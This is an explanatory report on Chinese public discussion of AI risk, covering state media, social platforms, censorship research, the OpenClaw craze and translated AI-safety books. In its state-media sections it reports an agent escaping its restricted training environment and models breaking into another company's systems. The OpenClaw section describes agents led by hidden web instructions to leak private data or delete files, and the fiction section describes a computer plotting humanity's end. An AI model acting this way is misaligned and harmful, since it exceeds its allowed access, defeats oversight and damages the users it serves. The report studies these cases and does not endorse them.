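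People's Daily had earlier covered job security under AI in Qiu's (2026) column *人工智能越来越强,咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗?* ("AI is getting stronger and stronger: are our rice bowls still secure?"), which followed the ministry's January announcement. Qiu compared AI to the steam engine and the assembly line, which had also caused fears of mass unemployment, and argued that each eventually created many new jobs. He told readers that anxiety was useless and hard work was what mattered. He also said that society should improve training and strengthen basic social security.

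The comparison with the steam engine leaves out how long "in the end" can take. China's economy was growing very quickly when workers in Shenyang lost their state jobs in the 1990s, but many never recovered what they had lost. The March reply to Citrini has a similar gap. It mentions taxes and transfers as options for governments in general, but the Chinese measures it lists are mostly risk assessments, support for hiring, new university courses and skills training.

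### From machine breakers to worried workers

State media used to be much less patient with people who feared automation. When drivers first protested against self-driving cars, Xinhua compared the critics to knitters who smash a sock-knitting machine as soon as they see it. It added that there was no need to see autonomous driving as "a monstrous threat", in ChinaTalk's translation. The comparison recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early 19th century. It makes fear of automation look like a reflex that the government doesn't need to address.

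ChinaTalk found that the tone softened as drivers' frustration continued, and that state-affiliated outlets began to treat anxiety about automation as a legitimate problem for the government to address. In a Huanqiu commentary, for example, Li attributes this anxiety to technology changing faster than the institutions that protect workers. Li warns that even new occupations such as labelling data for AI may not last, and that the labour market will not adjust quickly enough on its own.

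Xinhua's position had also changed by early 2026. After a Beijing arbitrator ruled against a company that had dismissed a worker because AI could do the job, Xinhua published a commentary supporting the decision. Xinhua argued that companies choose to adopt AI, so they should not pass the risks on to their staff.

*AI进入职场，真正要面对的可能不是机器* (Zhuang, 2026), a sociologist's commentary published on CCTV's website in August, gives the most sympathetic account of worker anxiety. It draws on a survey by Tencent and Fudan University that questioned the same 6,691 people twice. Of these, 54.3% were uneasy that AI could do the core tasks of their job, while 62.0% feared that someone better at using AI would replace them.

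The survey found that skilled users were more anxious about AI than beginners, scoring 71.3 against 60.5 on an index of personal anxiety. They were also much more confident that they could adapt, at 84.8 against 64.5. Zhuang argues that frequent users are more anxious because they can see which of their own skills are losing value, and know that their present advantage may not last.

Zhuang therefore thinks telling everyone to learn AI is not enough. A permanent employee may get training and real projects to practise on, whereas a delivery driver has to fit study around deliveries and family care. Unless someone discusses who provides and pays for the learning, people who lose their jobs will be blamed for not studying. CCTV's site published this a day after People's Daily advised readers to stop worrying and learn new skills, so state media do not all take the same view.

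By October 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued a policy opinion aimed at "effectively slowing" the replacement of workers by AI. Science and Technology Daily's *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”* (2026) presented the issue as a matter of people's basic livelihoods. The next day, People's Daily Online published *让“人机协同”跑赢“机器换人”* (2026), whose headline called for human-machine cooperation to outpace the replacement of people by machines.

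State media still offered reassurance, however. That same month, *科技焦虑，你我应怎样直面？* (2026), in People's Daily Overseas Edition, asked readers whether they were afraid of falling behind and treated this fear as something for "you and me" to face. State media now present both the older advice to adapt and the newer idea that the government and employers share responsibility.

ChinaTalk describes a similar change in coverage of AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. State media first celebrated a "golden period" for virtual people and suggested that they could help care for the elderly. After a companion app produced sexualised content harmful to minors, they focused on protecting children. In both cases state media became more critical once the harm was hard to ignore, so their early enthusiasm for a technology is a poor predictor of their later coverage.

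### Extinction and loss of control

In 2026, state media reported warnings that AI could cause human extinction. The clearest example is Hu (2026), *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* ("With loss-of-control incidents so frequent, does AI need to slow down?"), published in Science and Technology Daily on 1 October. Hu reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the American company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone within ten years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Hu also cited Bill Gates's warning of an AI-related event that could kill a billion people.

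Hu began with an incident at OpenAI on 20 September. The company had asked an AI agent to find the author of a blog post. When its search tool found nothing and its attempts to reach Google and Bing failed, the agent exploited a flaw in its restricted training environment and connected to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged the activity within 12 minutes, human reviewers intervened three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the training task after two and a half hours. The Chinese headline uses the term "loss of control" (失控) for such incidents. Staff could still stop this agent, but the incident was a warning sign of catastrophic loss of control, in which they would be unable to intervene successfully.

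Hu gave critics plenty of space. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the choice between speed and safety a false one. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared talk of extinction to science fiction and accused the industry of using it to attract attention and influence regulation. Hu concluded that neglecting safety and paying too much attention to it both seemed unwise. The article mentions no Chinese company, official or scientist, so readers could easily assume that the debate over extinction is an American one about American AI.

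People's Daily has covered loss of control more cautiously. Meng's August column was about an earlier incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems without being told to. Meng treated this as evidence that safety measures had fallen behind, and said AI should always remain under human control. He did not mention extinction or mass death.

Meng also drew a conclusion in China's favour, that open models can make AI safer. Safety restrictions had prevented engineers at the company that OpenAI's models attacked from using several closed models to examine the attack, so they ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on their own computers. Open models do help defenders in this way, but an attacker can also download one and run it where its developer cannot intervene. Meng then turned to Chinese weather warnings in Pakistan and smart farms in Brazil.

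No one appears to have published a count of how often state media mentioned extinction or loss of control in 2025 and 2026. Loss of control had become an acceptable subject by August 2026, when Xinhua's site and provincial outlets carried Meng's column about it. Extinction seems to come up much less often. Hu's article appeared in a specialist newspaper after a series of dramatic events in the United States, while the pieces by Zhuang, Wang and Li on CCTV's site and Huanqiu were about work. A Chinese reader is therefore much more likely to learn from state media that AI threatens jobs than that it might threaten human survival.

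### What foreign readers see

State media also publish in English, mainly for readers abroad. Xinhua's explanation of Chinese optimism about AI, for example, was a short English video from its international service, with a few lines of text and some emojis. This output is evidence of how the party wants foreigners to see Chinese opinion, and ordinary people in China may never see it.

Some English coverage is more critical, though. China Daily, for example, reported how many well-off parents worried about their children's job prospects. The newspaper's more critical material is often excerpted from interviews that experts gave to Chinese outlets. China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) came from an interview with the engineer Wu Hequan about the risks of AI agents. In *Skills and creativity at a premium in era of AI* (2026), the economist Cai Fang called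 on the government as well as workers to respond to AI's effect on jobs. Both articles carry a note that the views are not necessarily the newspaper's, which allows China Daily to publish warnings without endorsing them.

The emphasis of state media coverage can differ between languages, as it did during the OpenClaw craze. Science and Technology Daily's Chinese commentary concentrated on people's fear of falling behind. *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (2026), published in the newspaper's English edition on 21 March, dealt with the software's security. China Daily also warned of addiction and distorted perceptions of reality, but saw a promising era for AI agents and one-person companies. Readers of only the English articles could learn much about OpenClaw's risks but miss the anxiety about work that helped make it popular.

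### Does the coverage change minds?

*Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, by Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, is the best-known academic study of this coverage. It compared People's Daily with articles on WeChat and found that both presented AI largely positively. The study predates ChatGPT, so it does not cover how either has reported on chatbots, AI-related dismissals or warnings from American laboratories. No newer content analysis appears to measure everyday harms, job loss and catastrophic risk separately across the main state outlets. The evidence for the change of tone on automation therefore comes from selected articles, which can show that a view became publishable but not how common it was.

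There also appears to be no published study of whether state media coverage changes what people in China think about AI. Between January and March 2026, People's Daily repeatedly told readers not to worry about their jobs, but the share of Chinese respondents who expected AI to replace them was higher in that spring's Ipsos survey than in 2024. The reassurance did not prevent the rise, although the share might have been higher without it. The Tencent and Fudan survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could test this better if it also included questions about what news they follow.

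## What people say about AI on Chinese social platforms

In late June 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan published an open letter about falling incomes. Most of it concerned ride-hailing apps, but readers seized on the lines about driverless taxis, in which the company accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A couple of weeks later, one of the driverless cars hit a pedestrian. Sheehan reports that opinion on the accident was split, because the pedestrian was jaywalking and escaped serious injury. But the argument about drivers' livelihoods kept growing and became a top trending topic.

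Fraud can cause similar bursts of alarm. In May 2023 Reuters reported that a Weibo hashtag about AI scams "exploding across the country" had drawn more than 120 million views. The hashtag followed a case in which a fraudster obtained 4.3 million yuan by using AI to imitate the face of the victim's friend on a video call.

AI-made content also draws complaints about manners and taste. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) examines reactions to Comment Robert, a bot that replies uninvited to people's posts, including ones about television dramas, gender identity and whether high-speed trains should sell sanitary pads. When it answered a personal story too literally or provocatively, users reacted with curiosity, irony or discomfort. After the education adviser Zhang Xuefeng died in March 2026, an AI imitation of him appeared, built from his interviews and writings. Some people called this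 "cyber resurrection", while critics called it "cyber tomb raiding" (赛博盗墓), according to The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026).

Many users worry about losing their AI companions, while officials worry that people will become dependent on them. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) analysed 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies on Xiaohongshu between April and August 2026, when several companies restricted or closed companion services as new rules came in. Users saved old conversations and tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere, but often found that the records did not bring back the familiar personality. They shared instructions for saving data and argued over whether to blame the regulators or the companies. The sample came from discussions of the disruption, so it provides little evidence about people who use companions casually or wish they could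 stop.

### Jobs, money and the end of humanity

*Risk Characteristics and Semantic Imagery of Generative AI* (Kuang and Liu, 2024) comes closest to a study of all these risks together. Kuang and Liu used software to find groups of words that often occur together in discussions of AI risk on Zhihu. Users' short-term concern was ChatGPT's effect on information, and their long-term concern was AI's effect on human society. Users still treated AI as a fairly harmless risk that people take on voluntarily. The specific dangers they stressed were to national security and their own finances, and a common response was to learn more about AI.

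Kuang and Liu's category of long-term risks to society would include both fear of extinction and mass unemployment, so their results don't measure how much of the discussion was about an AI takeover.

Early discussion of AI-generated content on Weibo was largely about making money. *AIGC议题的动态演进与传播结构* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 19,403 Weibo posts with 13,286 posts on Twitter, now X, from September 2022 to March 2023. The relationship between humans and machines formed a separate topic on Twitter but not on Weibo, where two of the five topics were capital markets and share investment. Among the accounts behind the most influential 5% of posts, 30% of those on Weibo belonged to finance bloggers and 21% to technology bloggers, while the largest group on Twitter, at 21%, wrote about culture and scholarship.

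Sentiment was mostly positive on both platforms. By contrast, *AI冲击何以引发职业焦虑?* ("Why does the impact of AI cause career anxiety?") found mostly negative sentiment on Weibo between November 2022 and December 2024. Weibo users feared that their own abilities would fall short, that AI would replace whole occupations, and that unemployment would spread through society.

The difference is probably due largely to what the researchers looked for. Zhang and colleagues searched for "AIGC" (AI-generated content), a term that investors and people in the industry use far more than anxious office workers do. The other study was about unemployment, which people rarely write about positively. Neither result represents the mood of Weibo as a whole.

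Work also comes up in discussions of other subjects. *Intelligent education*, a study of more than 40,000 comments about generative AI in education on Bilibili, Weibo and Douyin, found that career development was one of four main themes. No published study appears to have compared the number of posts about extinction or loss of control with the number about jobs. The existing research, like the surveys, suggests that personal and economic worries are much more prominent, but it doesn't measure the difference.

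### Raising a lobster

The OpenClaw craze of early 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell enthusiasm from worry. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, an AI agent, in November 2025. Gordon (2026) explains in *‘Raise a lobster’* that OpenClaw works with a separate AI model that the user chooses. It provides the instructions for splitting a goal into smaller tasks, the connections to other software and a memory of earlier work. A shopkeeper could ask it to check her email every hour and answer routine questions about prices. To do this, it needs access to her accounts, and often to the files on her computer.

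OpenClaw's logo is a red lobster, so Chinese users called running the program "raising a lobster". Social media filled with promises that ordinary people could create agents to do their work and expand their businesses, according to Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). On a Friday afternoon in March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where engineers installed the program for students, retirees and office workers. Other engineers charged 500 yuan for a home visit. At one gathering in the city, people wore tall hats shaped like cooked lobsters, according to Futurism's *The Lobster*.

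The bills surprised many users. An agent repeatedly calls an AI model as it works, and the model's owner usually charges for every token, a small unit of text. Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) gives one company founder's estimate that two tasks cost about 1 yuan with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one. Even cheap tasks add up when an agent runs continuously, and OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026) records users who received unexpectedly high bills.

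OpenClaw was dangerous because of the same access that made it useful. A hidden instruction on a web page could cause an agent to send out private data, and some agents deleted emails or files that their owners wanted to keep. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* describes a backlash from "lobster victims" that prompted regulators to act. By mid-March, government agencies and state-owned companies had warned staff not to install it on work devices, and engineers were charging to remove it. According to Semafor, the craze subsided once users discovered what the agent could do to their computers.

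Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, wrote in a note quoted by Sheehan that the queues looked like grassroots adoption but were "closer to grassroots career panic". Youth unemployment is high, many careers have stalled, and Chinese media and short-video platforms keep repeating that anyone who learns the latest AI tool will get a well-paid job.

This explains why people with no clear use for an AI agent would queue for one. It explains less well why retirees did, or the grandmothers who, according to City News Service's *Latest Hot Tech Sensation Clamps Its Claws Into Public Fancy* (2026), joined in. Some people were probably just curious, and free installation made the agent easy to try.

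The same person can also feel both fear and enthusiasm. Shujing He, an analyst at the advisory firm Plenum, told Chan and Fu (*Workers in China worry over being replaced*, 2026) that people who fear replacement are often eager to try AI-based businesses. She also sees far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere. Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer whose Beijing employer laid him off with about 160 colleagues, told the same reporters that even if AI was a disaster, people had to use it because everyone else did. Nobody seems to have surveyed the people in the queues, so the share who were there because of panic is unknown.

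### Turning a colleague into a file

As the lobster craze faded, a joke about copying co-workers replaced it. On 30 March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published a tool called colleague.skill (同事.skill), which he had built in about four hours. A "skill" is a set of written instructions that an AI agent can load to do a particular kind of work. Users upload a colleague's chat logs, weekly reports and other documents, and the tool produces a skill that imitates how that person worked and wrote. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that Zhou wanted to spare workers repetitive tasks, for example when someone resigns and leaves behind many neglected documents.

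Office workers saw another use for it. The project collected more than 6,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, in five days, and people began to joke about "distilling" (蒸馏) one another. One popular line was "My skill has been uploaded, and my desk has been cleared." In another, laid-off colleagues were still on the server, keeping everyone company as tokens. Others said that some colleagues would only make the AI worse. People soon made imitations of bosses and former partners too.

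These jokes express a more specific worry than the general fear of replacement. A translator may lose work to a chatbot that someone else built, but a worker who documents her methods for a skill helps build her own substitute, and more conscientious reports make it a better copy. Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, responded with an "anti-distillation" tool that rewrites a document so that it still looks professional but no longer contains the useful knowledge. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes a test in which the tool was given advice to open a feature article with a character in a specific scene. The tool changed this to a statement that an opening can take different forms.

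Hou reports that a gaming media company in Shandong kept an AI copy of a former employee, with his consent, to answer routine questions and organise spreadsheets, and that some companies now require staff to package their experience as skills. The project has since produced a technical report, *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026), which proposes skills that people can inspect, correct and restore to an earlier version. The copies are still crude. Developers who made an AI copy of Zhang Xuefeng put the resemblance at only 50% to 60%.

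### A phrase for the mood

AI anxiety (AI焦虑) is the common Chinese phrase for fear of being replaced by AI or left behind by people who use it. ChinaTalk cites Chinese search data as evidence that this anxiety is growing, and Semafor reports that the phrase has been trending on WeChat. Search counts measure feeling only loosely, because they include searches by students, journalists and people with something to sell, but a rise can still show that a subject has become more familiar.

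The phrase has circulated alongside a remark by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that people will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI rather than to AI itself. Nvidia sells AI chips, so the remark also promotes its business. Rui Ma, who runs the research firm Tech Buzz China, calls the underlying feeling a fear of being obsolete.

Early in 2026 the investor Bob Chen published a widely shared parody of the Citrini scenario, set in China. In it, AI barely disturbs people in government offices and state companies, because they meet in old-fashioned rooms where staff refill the tea every ten minutes and nobody records anything an AI could read. Chen told ChinaTalk that there was some truth in this. Online anxiety about AI comes especially from young people who hoped for office careers, and many of them will never get one of these protected state jobs.

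### Who gains from alarm

Platforms generally rank posts by how likely people are to watch, share or reply to them, and a frightened reply counts as much as a happy one. A self-media author who writes that AI will change some office jobs over ten years will usually lose readers to one who writes that AI will replace accountants within six months.

Authors profit even more from fear when they sell a remedy. The best-known case is Li Yizhou, an influencer who sold a beginners' AI course for 199 yuan. After buyers complained about its quality in February 2024, his courses disappeared from WeChat and the platform stopped people from following his account. Sellers like Li have a reason to make AI look both unavoidable and easy to learn, since people won't buy a course if they think the danger is exaggerated or that nothing will help.

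Large companies benefit in a similar way. Tencent installed OpenClaw for free, but every working agent needs a model and often rented computing power, which cloud companies sell. The giveaway also produced free publicity, because a queue outside an office makes a good short video. Local governments added to the excitement. Shenzhen's Longgang district, for example, offered up to 10 million yuan to one-person companies.

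Legal liability, however, discourages platforms from hosting some kinds of alarm. A video that names an employer and urges its dismissed staff to gather outside is far riskier to host than one that tells viewers to "learn this tool or fall behind", which blames nobody in power. Platforms therefore have more reason to tolerate fear that leads people to buy something than fear that leads them to organise. This probably makes Chinese anxiety about AI look more individual, and less angry, than it is.

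### What censors remove

The best-known research on Chinese censorship supports this distinction. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts wrote software that collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites soon after they appeared, then checked which had been deleted. Censors had removed about 13%. Posts that harshly criticised the government were no more likely to be removed than others, but posts about events that could bring people onto the streets were much more likely to be, even when the author supported the government.

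The same researchers then ran an experiment, published in 2014, to rule out other differences between the posts as the explanation. They opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted their own posts, randomly varying whether each concerned a collective event and whether it supported or criticised the government. The potential for collective action again predicted removal, but criticism of the government did not.

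Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky challenged this in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019), arguing that many of the surviving critical posts in the original data concerned policies on which officials had invited comment. When they excluded those posts, criticism did attract censorship. The data also come from 2011, before Xi Jinping took power. The finding that censors prioritize posts about collective action has held up better than the claim that they tolerate criticism.

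Applied to AI, the theory predicts that posts saying "AI will take my job" will stay online, while calls to block driverless taxis will be removed. The Wuhan case may fit, since the rice-bowls argument trended while the drivers' rumoured strike left no trace online. Semafor reports the strike as fact, saying drivers paralysed the system by repeatedly hailing and cancelling cars. But Sheehan notes that such thorough deletion would be unusual.

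The companion users are harder to explain with this theory. They shared campaign materials and debated tactics in public, but Yuan and colleagues could still collect the discussions. Censors may see little danger in people petitioning a company about a chatbot. Any bolder calls to action may also have disappeared before the researchers could find them.

No order to remove posts about AI and jobs appears to have become public. The nearest documented measure is a broader two-month campaign that the CAC began in September 2025 against content that "maliciously incites negative emotions". Its targets included posts that spread panic, claims that hard work is useless, and accounts that exploit anxiety to sell courses. A platform could use such rules against someone like Li Yizhou, but also against a graduate who writes that AI has made her degree worthless.

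### Whose voices these are

Most people read far more than they post. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 7,017 users wrote the 19,403 Weibo posts, about 2.8 each, compared with 1.3 on Twitter. Xiaohongshu has about 400 million monthly users, but they are mainly urban and born after 1995. A 55-year-old factory worker is much less likely to appear in a study of either platform, and people who discuss a layoff only with friends on WeChat do not appear at all.

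Posts are therefore poor evidence of how many people hold a view, but better evidence of what people mean by it. Pollsters would probably not have thought to ask about being distilled into a file, and a survey answer such as "nervous" cannot show that a worker resents having to write the instructions for her own replacement. Posts also show roughly when a worry spreads, if censors have not interfered.

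### Why data centres cause little protest

Fieldwork can sometimes suggest why people say little online. The student who visited Guizhou learned that temporary workers build the data centres there, outsiders get the technical jobs, and young locals still leave the province to find work. When residents tried to think of an effect of the data centres, they most often mentioned the Big Data Expo, a provincial holiday each August when families visit technology exhibitions.

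One reason is that the United States is, by almost every measure, building many more AI data centres than China, so more Americans have reason to object to one.

Americans also have more ways to object. A landowner in the United States can refuse to sell, go to court or organise the neighbours. In China, the state owns urban land, which residents can only use for a fixed period, and villages collectively own rural land. Villagers could in theory lease land to a data centre and share the rent, but ChinaTalk reports that village heads often make such deals without the villagers' real consent. Environmental review is also weaker in China.

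These explanations are hard to separate, because people who expect a complaint to achieve nothing may stop thinking of the matter as something to complain about. The fieldwork also covered only one province, which the government has promoted as a centre for the industry. Villagers who had lost farmland to a data centre might have answered differently.

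## AI risk in translated books, film and popular science

Chinese social media users mostly discuss AI in terms of work and money, but tens of millions of people have paid to see *The Wandering Earth 2*, a science fiction film in which a computer plans the end of humanity. No book about AI risk has reached an audience close to that size. The film, released at the lunar new year in January 2023, took 4.03 billion yuan in mainland China, or about 80 million cinema visits at roughly 50 yuan a ticket. On the review site Douban, 1.2 million users gave it an average of 8.3 out of 10.

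### The computer called MOSS

In the film, the sun is about to engulf the Earth, so the world's governments build thousands of engines to push the planet out of the solar system. A quantum computer called the 550W helps run the project. During the credits, it calls itself MOSS, which is "550W" turned upside down, and reveals its part in the disasters that nearly wrecked the plan. It has concluded that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity.

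AI safety researchers would recognise this as a failure of alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people want. The computer pursues a goal most of the characters would share, using a method none of them would accept. *The Wandering Earth* (2019), which earned even more in China, has a milder version of this conflict, in which MOSS decides to abandon the Earth and save a space station carrying human embryos. *Fudan University MOSS 16B*, a technical profile of a chatbot named after the character, compares MOSS with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

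The state-owned China Film Group helped produce the sequel, the film regulator approved it, and China submitted it for an Oscar. Extinction by AI is clearly an acceptable subject for mass entertainment. It probably helps that the story is set under a future world government, so no Chinese company or official is blamed.

Four weeks after the premiere, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released China's first public rival to ChatGPT and named it MOSS. Shine's *ChatGPT-like chatbot by Fudan team triggers frenzy* described the fictional computer as the mastermind of "global projects as well as crises", so the press had noticed the name's darker side, but the name seems to have attracted people anyway. According to China Daily's *《流浪地球2》里的MOSS,被复旦大学做出来了* (2023), it drew a lot of attention online, and many people rushed to test the chatbot and share the results. Reuters reported tens of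 millions of hits on Weibo.

The real MOSS, a ChatGPT-like platform from Fudan University, was much less powerful than the fictional one. TechNode's *Fudan University's ChatGPT-like platform MOSS crashes due to high demand* (2023) reports that it failed within a day of its launch and that the team apologised for "a very immature model". The researchers had trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless. They also told Lin (2023), in *Chinese chatbot to be made open source*, that artificial general intelligence would become a reality within years.

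Viewers may have seen MOSS as a warning, an impressive machine or just a good villain. The reaction to the chatbot suggests that the film did not put people off AI, but the people who rushed to try the chatbot were hardly typical of the audience. No published study appears to have asked viewers whether the film changed their minds. The first part of the next film is due on 6 February 2027, so a pollster could ask the same people about losing control of AI before and after they see it.

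### Liu Cixin and older science fiction

Liu Cixin's original story, *The Wandering Earth*, has the moving planet but not the computer MOSS, which the filmmakers invented. Liu is China's most famous science fiction writer. Law & Liberty's *China's Three-Body Problem—and Ours* describes Chinese science fiction as an expression of the country's technological ambitions. According to a paper published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2023), Liu values the genre as a way to think about the future because a writer has to build a whole new world with its own economy, politics and culture.

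In Liu's best-known trilogy, which begins with *The Three-Body Problem*, the main threat comes from aliens rather than AI. But the books have made millions of Chinese readers familiar with the idea that a far more capable intelligence could destroy humanity without hating it, an idea central to arguments about catastrophic risk.

Chinese readers came late to stories about machines turning on people. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of AI ethics in China and the European Union, notes that the science fiction available in China in the early 20th century was mostly translated Soviet work and mostly for children. That supply stopped after China broke with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, so the public missed the darker visions of writers such as the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. The paper contrasts this with the common Western story in which a machine becomes conscious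 and tries to overpower people. This may help to explain the attitudes of older people, but students who grew up with MOSS, the AI in the Chinese *Wandering Earth* films, have seen that story on screen.

### A long essay on Zhihu

Non-fiction about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, reached many Chinese internet users through a two-part essay that the American writer Tim Urban published on his blog, Wait But Why, in January 2015. Urban describes narrow AI, which can do one thing such as play chess, then explains why general intelligence is so hard to build and what might follow if someone built it. In one example, a company builds a machine to practise handwriting, and it becomes superintelligent and kills everyone because people might interfere with its task.

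A Zhihu user writing as 谢熊猫君 ("Mr Panda Xie") soon translated the essay into Chinese to answer a question about why Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning people about AI. The translation was free, funny and easy to forward, and it was probably the first detailed account of the argument that many Chinese readers had seen. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) corrected many details in the original English posts but thought they were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject in a decade.

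Urban's essay gives as much space to hope as to fear, since he thinks superintelligence could also make people immortal. The essay could leave readers frightened of the technology or eager for it.

Hawking was another popular source. He opened a Weibo account in 2016 and quickly gained millions of followers. In 2017 he told a Beijing technology conference by video that AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The AI ethics website of the University of Science and Technology of China still has an English copy of his essay *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* Science magazines and Bilibili channels also explain AI to large audiences, but nobody appears to have counted how often they discuss catastrophic risk.

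### How a foreign book gets published

A foreign book needs more intermediaries than a blog post. A mainland company first buys the rights to publish it in simplified Chinese. Only state-licensed publishing houses can issue the book number that shops need to sell it legally. Private companies therefore often choose the title, pay the translator and run the marketing, while a state publisher supplies the number and takes political responsibility.

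Editors at the licensed publishing house read the text several times and can ask for cuts or rewording. PEN America, a writers' organisation, reported in 2015 that some foreign authors did not know what editors had removed from the Chinese versions of their books. Publishers often add a preface or endorsements by a Chinese scientist or executive, which can influence how readers understand the argument. They then promote the book through online shops, WeChat accounts and livestreams. Apps such as Dedao also sell audio summaries of about half an hour, so some people know a book's argument without reading it.

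Most of the main books on AI risk have come through this process.

| Book | Mainland title | Meaning of the Chinese title | Publisher and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2016), in *Superintelligence* | 《超级智能:路线图、危险性与应对策略》 | Superintelligence: roadmap, dangers and coping strategies | CITIC Press, 2015 |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | 《生命3.0:人工智能时代人类的进化与重生》 | Life 3.0: humanity's evolution and rebirth in the age of AI | Zhejiang Education, 2018 |
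| Russell, *Human Compatible* | 《AI新生:破解人机共存密码》 | AI's new life: cracking the code of human-machine coexistence | CITIC Press, 2020 |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | 《危崖:生存性风险与人类的未来》 | The precipice: risks to survival and the future of humanity | CITIC Press, 2021 |
| Christian (2020), in *The Alignment Problem* | 《人机对齐:如何让人工智能学习人类价值观》 | Human-machine alignment: how to make AI learn human values | Hunan Science and Technology, 2023 |
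| Harari, *Nexus* | 《智人之上:从石器时代到AI时代的信息网络简史》 | Above Homo sapiens: a brief history of information networks from the Stone Age to the age of AI | CITIC Press, 2024 |

CITIC Press, which has published several of the strongest Western warnings about AI, belongs to a large state-owned conglomerate. In one of them, *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. AI is the largest single risk in that estimate.

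Of these authors, Yuval Noah Harari has by far the most readers. *Sapiens*, his history of humanity, has well over 100,000 ratings on Douban, while the specialist books have far fewer. Many people in China have therefore probably read in a popular history, rather than a book on AI safety, that AI could take power from humans.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, but that there is still time to change course. It is unclear whether the book has a mainland edition. Its argument would be harder to soften than those of the earlier books, because the title states the conclusion and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to build superhuman AI. An editor might hesitate to publish it because China's government wants AI used throughout the economy, but the subject alone would not rule out publication.

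### What the translations change

The English edition of *Human Compatible*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, is subtitled "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control". The mainland Chinese title drops "control" and refers to cracking the code of coexistence, although a further line calls this humanity's last big question. Russell argues that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. He proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want, and so have a reason to accept correction. "Coexistence" describes the result he hopes for, but someone who sees only the cover would not learn that he thinks AI could destroy humanity.

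The Chinese translation of *Human Compatible* is also out of date, because it came out three years before the new British edition, which added an afterword (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023*, 2023).

Other titles are softer too. The Chinese title of *The Alignment Problem* drops the word "problem" and presents the book as a guide to making AI learn human values. Censorship may not be the reason, since publishers everywhere like to sell solutions. In Taiwan, where publishers have no censors to satisfy, *Superintelligence* has a subtitle that means "the best answer to AI risk" (AI風險的最佳解答), although Bostrom set out to explain the danger more than to solve it.

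The technical terms have everyday associations that the English ones lack:

- "Alignment" is 对齐, the word for lining up text or objects. Office workers also use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan, so it can sound like a routine adjustment.
- "Superintelligence" is 超级智能 on the mainland. 智能 is also the "smart" in "smartphone", which makes the term sound a little like a product feature. The Taiwanese edition uses 超智慧, whose second part can also mean wisdom.
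- "Existential risk" is 生存性风险 in the title of Ord's book, literally "risk to survival". Ord's definition is broader, and includes a permanent tyranny in which people survive but humanity has lost its future. 生存 also appears in the ordinary phrase for the pressure of making a living.

None of these translations is wrong, and a careful reader will learn the definitions from the text. The choice of translation matters more for people who see only a headline, who may take 生存 to mean making a living.

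No one appears to have published a line-by-line comparison of these translations with the originals, so it is not known whether editors cut anything important. *Nexus* would be the most revealing to check, because in the English edition Harari argues that AI endangers dictators in particular, since a system that manipulates one ruler can gain control of a whole state.

### What readers and translators made of them

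Scattered comments give some idea of how readers responded to the books. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* opens with a story in which a secret team uses a powerful AI called Prometheus to gain control of the world. One Chinese reader posted notes on the book, titled *《生命3.0》(Life 3.0)*, on a site for software developers. The reader put "science fiction" in quotation marks when describing the story and remarked on how cute the book's illustrations are. Most of the notes are extracts on what life and intelligence are. This is only one reader, but the notes show that a person can enjoy the book without treating it as a warning.

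Some translators took the danger more seriously. Li Qingcheng of Nankai University translated *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with machines. According to *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), Li thought society could not rely on Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people, and had to constrain the people who make the machines. In the same debate Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, said research was then mainly on weak AI, which handles particular tasks. They could both be right, since Li was talking about responsibility and Zhou about timing. But Zhou's argument is much weaker now than in 2017, because general-purpose systems have become so capable.

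### Hinton in Shanghai

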